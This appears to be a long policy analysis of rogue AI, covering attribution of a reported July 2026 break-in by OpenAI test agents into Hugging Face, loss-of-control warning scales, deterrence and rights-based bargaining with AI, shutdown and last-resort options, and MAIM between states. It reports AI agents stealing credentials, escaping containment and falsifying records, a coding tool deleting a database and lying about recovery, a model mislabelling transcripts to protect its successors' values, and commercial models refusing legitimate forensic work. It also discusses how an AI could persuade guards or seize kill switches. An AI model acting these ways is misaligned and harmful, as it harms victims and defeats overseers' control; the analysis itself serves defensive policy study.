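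The attack came from models that their own developer was testing with reduced safeguards, and the developer had lost track of what they were doing. Hugging Face had mentioned two other possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions.

OpenAI describes how it made the connection:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in has affected its data |
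| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research network, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files from an online account that its agents had used for storage, and contacts Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Hugging Face replies that it has already replaced two of the credentials, and that the same account and the name of an OpenAI server have appeared in its own investigation |
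| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI identified its agents four days after the public disclosure and nine days after they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Nine days is slightly longer than the week in RAND's story, even though the conditions were much easier. Both companies wanted to solve the case and were willing to compare evidence, and the agents hardly tried to hide from people. The agents were also still breaking into OpenAI's network on 19 July, which set off the alert. If they had stopped after Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find them.

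Hugging Face's own records contained some of the evidence needed to identify the source of the attack. But the name of an OpenAI server would not have proved that OpenAI was the source, since an outside hacker could have broken into OpenAI first. The link became convincing only when the two companies' investigations found the same credentials and the same storage account.

In its first public account, Hugging Face described a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses, whereas OpenAI (2026) emphasised stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws. The agents had used all of these. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record. Two rival governments might have taken such differences as a sign that one of them was lying.

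The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Investigators would have found the company's server name in an American victim's records, and many officials would have taken that as evidence of state involvement. If the company had then said that a test had gone wrong, officials would have had little reason to believe it without seeing the agents' instructions.

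Analysing the attack also proved harder than Hugging Face expected. It first gave its logs to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) uses this to question the assumption that American AI is always good for American security and Chinese AI always bad. It is also a reason for a government to approve, before an emergency, a model that it can run itself, so that it does not lose the important first days of an investigation looking for one.

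Other attributions have been far slower. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research health spending broke into an Australian government statistics service and gained access to three other government systems. OpenAI took almost three months to tell the government, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*.

It is also unclear which authority would investigate such cases. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who build rogue models to commit crimes. That may be a reasonable rule for prosecutions, but investigators cannot apply it at the start of a case, because they do not yet know whether anyone intended a crime.

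### Warning signs before an attack

Governments can also look for signs that AI systems in general are becoming harder to control. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, adapt a method that American intelligence agencies used during the Cold War to spot preparations for attack, such as troop deployments. They call a behaviour to watch for an "indicator" and documented evidence of it an "indication". They propose seven indicators:

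- scheming, which means secretly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing to behave well
- manipulation, including coordination with other AI systems to escape security controls
- deception, or creating false beliefs in people
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or hiding errors to avoid correction
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, or harmful pursuit of a goal learned in training
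- drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour after deployment

The paper combines these into five warning levels above a baseline of zero. "Production" here means ordinary use outside research and testing.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
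| 3, high | Similar production incidents in different settings, two or more indicators in one system, or growing frequency and sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems able to operate outside their limits that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Failed controls, ineffective correction and large-scale harm; or a system that has pursued misaligned objectives on its own, with effects cascading through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

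Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level applied in February. The incidents made public since then justify at least Level 3. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations in broadly similar ways. Most of the models were being tested at the time, but Level 1 does not fit because the effects spread well beyond the tests.

The July attack also showed at least three of the indicators. The agents acquired credentials without permission and coordinated to escape their controls, which counts as manipulation under the paper's broad definition. The institute has cited goal misgeneralisation. The harm was measurable, since Hugging Face had to rebuild servers. The evidence of strategic concealment is weaker, because the agents' attempts to falsify their records were small and obvious. It is also doubtful that production incidents were widespread.

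However, the second way to reach Level 4 requires neither. The July attack meets that test because the agents operated outside their limits and broke through the controls meant to contain them. A stricter reader who insists on widespread incidents in ordinary use would assign only Level 3.

The attack could almost meet the second criterion for Level 5 as well, because it spread from OpenAI's systems through a third party to Hugging Face. But the two companies regained control within days and the damage was limited, so calling it an emergency would leave no higher level for a much worse attack.

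Apollo Research's scale puts the same attack in its lowest band, deviation. The two results are compatible because Apollo measures harm, while the institute looks mainly at behaviour. The ratings on a warning scale should rise before serious damage occurs.

The bigger problem is that minor incidents can meet most of the criteria for a high level. The coding tool that wiped a company's database in 2025 also created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that recovery was impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming, so this one case meets three indicators and also involves concealment and harm. They also cite a study that found security flaws in about 12 percent of more than 7,700 AI-generated code files, and class these flaws as goal misgeneralisation. Because the indicators are so broad, a high level is a poor guide to how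 close a serious attack is.

The scale can help investigators decide how seriously to take the possibility of a rogue AI, though it cannot identify the attacker. Suppose they start with a 50 percent chance that a state was responsible for a break-in, 45 percent for a criminal and 5 percent for an AI acting alone. They then learn that the intruder ignored everything valuable and took only test data. If a state would do this in 10 percent of its attacks, a criminal in 2 percent and an AI acting alone in 50 percent, the chance that an AI acted alone rises to about 30 percent, but a state remains the most likely culprit, at about 60 percent. If they had started at 20 percent for an AI acting alone, and reduced the other two in proportion, the same clue would have raised that chance to about 67 percent.

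These numbers are illustrative, but investigators need a realistic starting estimate, which is hard to make when incidents are disclosed late. Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations as early as April, but the company disclosed this only on 30 July, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. Google's break-ins in May and the Australian case in June became public in September. An official relying on public reports on 1 July would have known about none of these incidents and would probably have started with too low an estimate.

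## Could a hostile AI system be deterred, bargained with or shut down?

People could probably shut down a hostile AI system while it ran on a few computers they could find. If it had spread around the world, they would have only drastic measures left, which would do great harm and might not work. Threats and offers might restrain a system before that point, but only if people had some leverage over it.

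### What deterrence requires

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the actor expect to lose more than it would gain. It works on an adversary that has something to lose, understands the threat, believes it, and can choose not to act. Two nuclear-armed states meet these conditions fairly well. Each has cities to lose, can read the other's warnings and watch its missile tests, and commands its own forces.

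An AI system that can copy itself loses little when someone deletes one copy, and some of OpenAI's July agents risked their own runs to help the others. To deter such a system, people would have to threaten whatever it is in effect pursuing, and they may not know what that is. Compute is the best guess, since almost any goal requires it, but people can threaten a system's compute only if they know where it runs.

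Understanding is the easiest condition to meet, because today's models can understand a warning as well as most people. Delivering the warning may be harder. The rogue agents in RAND's crisis exercise did not communicate, and a message that reaches one copy of a system may not reach the rest.

A threat is believable if the government could carry it out and probably would. A threat to shut down the internet isn't believable, because the shutdown would also hurt the government's own hospitals and banks. For deterrence to work, the AI also has to expect better treatment if it holds back. If the government means to delete a rogue AI regardless of what the AI does next, the AI has no reason to hold back.

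A system made of many copies may be unable to hold back, because it may have no equivalent of a general who can order every copy to stand down. Some behaviour may also be a habit left over from training, which does not depend on expected consequences. Current models sometimes respond to consequences, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it mislabelled transcripts to protect future models' values, but that does not show that a threat of punishment would restrain them.

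Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that deterrence would work. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argue that once an AI can replicate, manipulate information and secure its own compute or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect. Help Net Security made this sound more definite in *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security*, reporting that a rogue AI "would not fit within existing deterrence frameworks". The paper's own wording varies, from a heading that says deterrence "might not make sense" to a statement below it that the AI "cannot be coerced by the promise of retaliation".

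The argument fills only one short passage, and part of it is puzzling because the AI that Generous and colleagues describe is self-preserving and so has something to lose. Their stronger point is that by the time an AI has secured its own compute, people may have nothing left to threaten it with. An AI that still runs on rented or hijacked computers would be easier to threaten.

They call for disciplined monitoring, dedicated response teams and more secrecy. AI companies train models on public text, which includes plans for detecting and fighting a rogue AI. This also affects deterrence, because an AI trained on published analyses could work out which threats its opponents consider unworkable.

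Penalties can also work without influencing any system's choices. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a population of AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned variants leave 20 percent of resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything. If monitors catch a misaligned variant 30 percent of the time and take away half its resources, its expected loss is 15 percent, so it still keeps more than an aligned one and spreads. If monitors catch it half the time, its expected loss rises to 25 percent and misaligned variants die out.

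But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. In this example, the misaligned variants take over once they make up more than 20 percent of the population. The method works more by removing misaligned systems than by deterring them, and it works only on systems that people can still inspect.

### Offering terms

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reduces the problem to one comparison, in which an AGI that people trust will cooperate only if it gains more from peace than from fighting. Threats reduce what it gains from fighting, and offers increase what it gains from peace.

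*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues in detail for offering AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue over harm, as companies can. The purpose is to protect people, and the argument does not depend on whether an AI is conscious.

Under present law, a company owns its AI and may delete it. A misaligned AI has good reason to resist the company, which has good reason to replace it. Extra penalties do not deter the AI further, because it already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

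| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are illustrative. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A simple right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose people stop deleting the AI but still make it work for them. The AI will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it could expect from fighting, and people will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to share, but not if a successful attack brought only 3,999, even though the two sides would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.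 The AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last, because people would gain by taking it away.

A contract not to fight would be worthless, because if an AI broke it by overthrowing humanity, no court would remain to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for compute. In the model, each such trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than 5,000, which makes trading more profitable than attacking.

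Peace is still not guaranteed, because Salib and Goldstein's solution is, as they acknowledge, a "stag hunt", a game in which both sides do best by cooperating but each will attack if it expects the other to. They think legal rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

The result also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less) and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 (3 divided by 0.001), and attacking is again the better choice unless the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. Frequent trading would help, because less time between trades means a smaller discount per trade.

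### How long would the terms hold?

A bargain depends on what each side could get by fighting. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 percent, it can expect 72 percent from fighting and people can expect 8 percent, so a peaceful deal might leave people with little more than 8 percent.

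Mohseni works out when an AI that does not care about people would still accept a deal that left people better off than before AI. People have two kinds of leverage: the share of its output that the AI would lose without their work and infrastructure, and the share they could make it lose in a conflict. The AI would accept such a deal only if these two shares add up to more than the share of resources that people need.

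Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of them to live as well as before. An AI that would lose 15 percent of its output without people, and another 10 percent in a conflict, could accept a deal that gave them a fifth, because it would lose 25 percent by fighting. Later it automates more of its supply chain and would lose only 5 percent without people. Its output has also grown tenfold, so the same damage in a conflict now amounts to 1 percent. People's leverage has fallen to 6 percent, and the AI would no longer accept that deal.

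Salib and Goldstein expect trade to stay worthwhile for a long time because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than people at everything could gain by leaving less valuable jobs to them and using its computing time for the most valuable ones. Mohseni replies that people must contribute more than the share they need, and that they can charge for their help only if the AI can't get it from someone else. Salib and Goldstein agree that trade would end if the AI and people competed for something scarce, such as energy, or if the AI could win a war while losing almost nothing. The dispute is mainly about how soon that would happen.

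An AI whose power is growing also cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms once it is stronger. Mohseni therefore wants binding arrangements made while people can still halt AI development. He warns against a rule that halts every AI above a certain level of ability, because it would give any capable AI that would rather continue, aligned or not, a reason to hide its abilities.

Rights might also make an AI more dangerous, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would withhold any right to self-improvement, unsupervised copying or privacy, and would attach duties to the rights they grant. They argue that conflict is almost certain without rights, so at worst granting them would delay it. But they admit that an AI might use the delay to become unbeatable.

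*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a contract that would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and of the compute it needs to exist. It argues that AIs would keep to the contract partly because it would protect them from each other. But people could not lawfully retrain or switch off an AI that had these rights, so they would give up much of their leverage before any bargaining began.

Current AI systems are poor bargaining partners. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that stable cooperation requires three conditions and that AI development meets none of them. Developers cannot see what goals their systems are pursuing, and the systems have no reason to believe that people are looking after their welfare and no recourse if people break their word.

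Bargaining with an AI that had already escaped would be even harder. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player, which is reasonable only if the copies share a goal and coordinate. A government could not be sure it was negotiating with every copy, or that the others would keep an agreement one of them had made. So offering a deal seems more useful for preventing a system from going rogue than for stopping one that already has.

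### Switching it off early

Limited measures are the natural first response, because they do the least damage to everyone else.

| Measure | What it does | When it stops being enough |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | Locks the AI out of accounts | The AI has other logins, or uses a flaw that needs none |
| Isolating a data centre | Keeps copies inside from spreading or receiving messages | Copies already run elsewhere |
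| Cutting power | Stops every copy on the site once backup power runs out | Copies run elsewhere, or nobody can spare the other services on the site |

Such measures were enough for Hugging Face in July. At OpenAI, however, the agents regained access with key material that earlier agents had left behind, so defenders need to find every key an intruder has in order to lock it out.

All three measures would fail against an AI that had even one working copy on a computer the authorities did not know about or could not reach, because that copy could start spreading again.

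*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* recommends installing remote kill switches for networks and whole data centres, along with automatic ones that trip when a process uses too much compute. Developers, board members and political leaders could each force a shutdown, so one reluctant executive could not block it. However, each additional person with access is someone else an attacker could impersonate, and an AI that gained control of the switches could turn off its opponents' computers. According to the essay, kill switches would be invaluable against an AI of roughly human ability, but a superintelligence could probably stop people from using them.

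### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), considers what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread, or was about to spread, around the world and threatened the survival of the government or humanity. It covers only measures with global reach that the country might take alone and at short notice. Players in the exercise run by Smith and colleagues asked for means of counterattack, which these measures would partly provide. Vermeer told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work.

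#### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, possibly enough to destroy small components connected to it.

Each explosion would produce a field of more than 75 percent of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The atmosphere would need time to recover between explosions, but how long is unknown.

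The pulse might also fail to disable the data centres it was meant to hit. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Power lines are more exposed, so the explosions could cut off the AI's electricity, but they would also cripple the power, computing and communications that people needed to survive and fight back. The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear-armed states, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable. He thinks that if the authorities know which data centres to hit, they would probably do better to cut the power to them.

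#### Shutting down the internet

A shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest "backbone" companies all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all of them, and many are based abroad.
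- **Disabling the directory.** The domain name system translates names into numerical addresses. At its top are 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. Stored copies of the directory would keep working for a while, but most lookups would probably fail after a day.
- **Disconnecting hardware.** More than 1,000 exchange points join networks together, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would find other routes through private links and satellites.

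Vermeer thinks the directory is the easier target, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. It might also find new routes through smaller networks after the backbone companies withdrew theirs. People would be worse off than the AI in some respects, because payments, public safety, industrial controls and military systems all depend on the internet.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove every copy and coordinate that work without the internet. Vermeer doubts that the United States could carry out an effective shutdown without other countries' help.

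#### Sending AI against AI

Defenders could also release specialised AI programs, of which Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the computers the rogue AI was using and waste their processing power, leaving less for the AI. A "hunter/killer" would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

Both would have to break into computers and stay there, as the rogue AI had done. The vermin would also need to change themselves fast enough to avoid deletion. Built-in off switches would make them easier to remove after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switches and use them first.

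A hunter/killer AI has a similar problem, because the restrictions that keep it under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. But its makers could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to piece together computing power from hijacked devices.

Vermeer thinks this option would damage infrastructure less than the others and is more likely to work. But it is highly speculative, and the country might end up with a second AI it could not control. Vermin would also slow any hospital or bank computers they occupied.

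He suggests combining the options, for instance by releasing the specialised AI before shutting down the internet, because a hunter/killer would probably need the network to reach its targets. He doubts that even a combination would be enough, and concludes that governments should agree on coordinated national and local responses before a crisis and put most of their effort into preventing one.

### Hardening infrastructure in advance

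Hardening means making power grids, water supplies and weapons difficult to attack before anyone tries. Unlike deterrence, it works even if an AI has nothing to lose or doesn't understand a threat. It also protects against criminals, hostile governments and open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a RAND paper, offers the hypothesis that hardening could hold even against a superintelligence. According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a critical commentary, the safeguards the RAND paper recommends include air gaps (keeping a computer off all networks), Faraday cages (metal enclosures that block radio signals), limits on how fast data can flow, and cryptography. The hypothesis is plausible because even a superintelligence faces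 physical limits and cannot, for example, send a command over a connection that does not exist.

Other RAND papers support preparation more generally. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AGI takes. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy.

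The commentary objects that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap, and someone can always persuade an employee to open a cage or reveal a password. Cryptography also looks less secure than when RAND wrote, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since found weaknesses in it.

RAND would counter persuasion by requiring several people to act together. Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of persuading any one guard and must persuade all five. If the guards decide independently, it succeeds in about 0.24 percent of attempts. But if it can make 300 separate attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 52 percent. One convincing forged order might also fool all five guards. The rule works much better if a failed attempt raises an alarm and each guard checks the order through a different channel.

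The number of targets is a more serious problem than the difficulty of protecting any one of them. Defenders would have to protect nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food and water, power stations and self-driving cars, while an attacker needs only one weak point. A superintelligence might also invent a weapon that nobody had thought to guard against. The RAND commentary accepts that experts would have to keep re-evaluating the safeguards, which could take years, and that AI might improve faster than that. It still supports hardening, because AI progress may be slow enough for it to help.

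The case for hardening is much stronger against agents like those in July, which used familiar hacking techniques. Its effectiveness against a superintelligence remains a hypothesis, because nobody can test a safeguard on an attacker that does not yet exist.

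## How does the possibility change relations between rival states?

Rival states share the danger that AI might escape control, but this doesn't automatically make them cooperate. A country that rushes to build more powerful AI may gain an advantage over its rivals, while an escaped system could harm all of them. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each have a reason to race and a reason to want the other to slow down.

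### A game with two racers

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both make the same choice, neither pulls ahead and each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. Racing also creates a chance of a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 100. That chance is *p* if one state races and 2*p* if both do. The numbers are illustrative.

Racing adds 5 to a state's payoff whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the payoff rises from 5 to 10, and if the rival races, it rises from 0 to 5. In both cases racing raises the chance of disaster by *p*, which lowers the state's payoff by 100*p* on average. So racing is the better choice only when *p* is below 5 percent.

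The table shows what one state can expect at two values of *p*.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 3%: hold back | 5 | −3 |
| *p* = 3%: race | 7 | −1 |
| *p* = 8%: hold back | 5 | −8 |
| *p* = 8%: race | 2 | −11 |

At 3 percent, both states race and each can expect to lose 1, although each would have gained 5 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between people and AI in Salib and Goldstein's model. At 8 percent, each state holds back even if it knows the other is racing, so neither needs a treaty.

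The two states do worst when *p* is just below the threshold. Between 2.5 and 5 percent, each still does better by racing, but both can expect a net loss. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* uses the term "suicide region" for a similar situation, in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first.

A government can act only on its own estimate of *p*. Suppose one government puts *p* at 3 percent and races, while another puts it at 8 percent and holds back. By its own estimate, the cautious state expects to lose 8, when it could have gained 5 if its rival had also held back. So it should be willing to give up as much as 13 to stop the rival, whether by persuasion, a bribe or sabotage.

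Published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ so widely that officials who trust different experts could easily place *p*, the extra risk that one state creates by racing, on opposite sides of the threshold. However, these estimates do not measure *p* itself.

The threshold also depends on how bad the disaster would be. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that before the first atomic test, scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. For that to be the threshold in this game, the loss from a disaster would have to be about 1.7 million instead of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of 10 percent or more to avoid falling behind.

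### What the game leaves out

The first game assumes that two racers are twice as dangerous as one. In a RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume instead that a single racer creates the whole risk. A state that holds back while its rival races faces the same danger as if both raced, and it also loses the race, so it will race whenever it expects its rival to. If the risk is high enough, it is stable for both states to hold back, but also for both to race. Each state therefore needs to know that the other is holding back, which makes verification much more valuable than in the first game.

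Which assumption is better depends on how control would be lost. A second racer adds to the danger if each project is a separate chance for a system to escape, but adds little if the danger comes only from whichever system first reaches a certain level. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, assumes the second case and also finds that high risk makes mutual restraint stable. The risk of disaster must exceed 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

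A careful state might still win the race. Suppose that in the RAND model the first state to reach AGI gets 10, the other gets 0, and a careful state has a 20 percent chance of beating a racing rival. Racing then adds only 3 to a state's expected payoff, and the threshold falls from 5 to 3 percent.

Governments choose repeatedly between racing to build AGI and developing it carefully. If a rival breaks an understanding to hold back, they can punish it by racing too, but in the model of Abraham and colleagues the arrival of AGI ends the game, so punishment is no longer possible. Suppose racing yields 2 units more than careful development if AGI arrives this year, and 0.5 units less if it doesn't, because careful development avoids damaging accidents. Mutual restraint is then stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given year is below 20 percent. If this is right, restraint will get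 harder to maintain as AGI approaches, which is also when the danger is greatest.

Winning a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) may gain a state less than its leaders imagine. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems offline. A nuclear-armed state that lost the race would still be too dangerous to invade. But in the same collection Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a false belief that the winner takes everything could still start a war.

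Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race to AGI could be safer, because the greatest danger lies in a long, uncertain period beforehand when each side may misjudge the other's progress. Miles Brundage replies that haste leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. The July attack fits Brundage's account better, because OpenAI lost track of what its own agents were doing, though that does not prove that competition was to blame.

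Rival states can sabotage each other as well as race or hold back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models these choices as a game between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the simplest version of the game both choose sabotage. Adding decisive new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Adding shared risks that build up over time can make cooperation possible.

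### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect states to deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War.

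*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival close to superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control the system. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. The paper's main concern is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. The paper considers loss of control the likely result of starting such a process at full speed with current safeguards.

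A threatened state could respond in increasingly drastic ways:

1. spy on the developer's staff, messages and buildings
2. secretly sabotage the project, for instance by corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often
3. openly attack data centres or their power stations with malware
4. attack them physically
5. widen the conflict, for example by threatening targets unrelated to AI

Protecting a project from all this would be very difficult. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and a disloyal employee could still sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, with no need for a treaty.

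They still think states should take steps to keep it stable. Governments should say in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. States should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. The aim is to delay superintelligence until states have better ways to check on each other.

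One difficulty with deterring a rogue AI is that it may have no known interests to threaten. MAIM avoids this by threatening a government, which has plenty to lose and can cancel the project.

#### Can states see what their rivals are doing?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states cannot reliably tell how close their rivals are to superintelligence. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Progress can be sudden, the work is spread across many laboratories, and governments may lie about how far they have got. A rival may also mistake spying meant to judge a project's danger for an attempt to steal its technology.

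A state might miss a rival's dangerous AI project or attack a harmless one. Suppose one in 20 of the rival's large projects is dangerous, and intelligence agencies flag 90 percent of those but also 10 percent of the harmless ones. If the state sabotaged every flagged project, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that inspections would help, and that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which is enough time to react. The uncertainty would exist without MAIM, but a state that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects is more likely to act on a mistaken report, so the problem is worse under MAIM than under a policy of restraint. OpenAI needed a week to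 discover what its own agents had done in July, and a foreign intelligence agency might find it even harder to judge whether a project was under control.

#### Would sabotage lead to war?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats objections to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) that he and two RAND colleagues had made earlier. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. If one of them reached superintelligence before it was attacked, it could probably block the attack. Each would also watch the other with something close to paranoia. Finally, Cold War deterrence relied on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on attacking first.

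Mazarr and his colleagues also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state, because it loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, since a determined rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky methods. They see sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power. They expect it to start with small steps that show growing alarm, and argue that it can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

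These replies are hard to reconcile. The original paper recommends attacks that look like ordinary faults, because they cause little diplomatic damage. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will fix it and carry on, unaware that it has been warned. Sabotage obvious enough to serve as a warning could also start a diplomatic dispute.

#### What would trigger an attack?

Critics also object that MAIM has no clear threshold for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large group of AI systems designing their successors without people would clearly justify one. They add that vague threats can work too. American generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

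That example is only partly reassuring, because a national blackout is sudden and visible to everyone, while AI companies are handing research over to AI gradually. Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that AI had already begun helping to build better AI across the industry, including at Anthropic. If a state threatens to attack once a rival's AI research becomes fully autonomous, the two sides may disagree about whether that has happened.

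### Remedies that conflict

Mitre has stressed that progress on one of RAND's five problems can make another worse. Suppose the United States fears that China will be first to build a decisive cyber weapon (the first problem, wonder weapons), so it speeds up its own AI programme. This makes it less likely to come second. But less time for testing makes it more likely that a system will escape (the fourth problem), and China may respond by speeding up too or by preparing sabotage (the fifth).

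Other remedies could conflict in similar ways.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it may make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Keep model weights and research secret | Nonexperts making weapons | Instability, because rivals have to guess how advanced a project is |
| Let foreign inspectors into data centres | Instability | Wonder weapons, if the inspectors steal useful designs |
| Slow down alone | AI acting independently | The balance of power, if rivals keep going |

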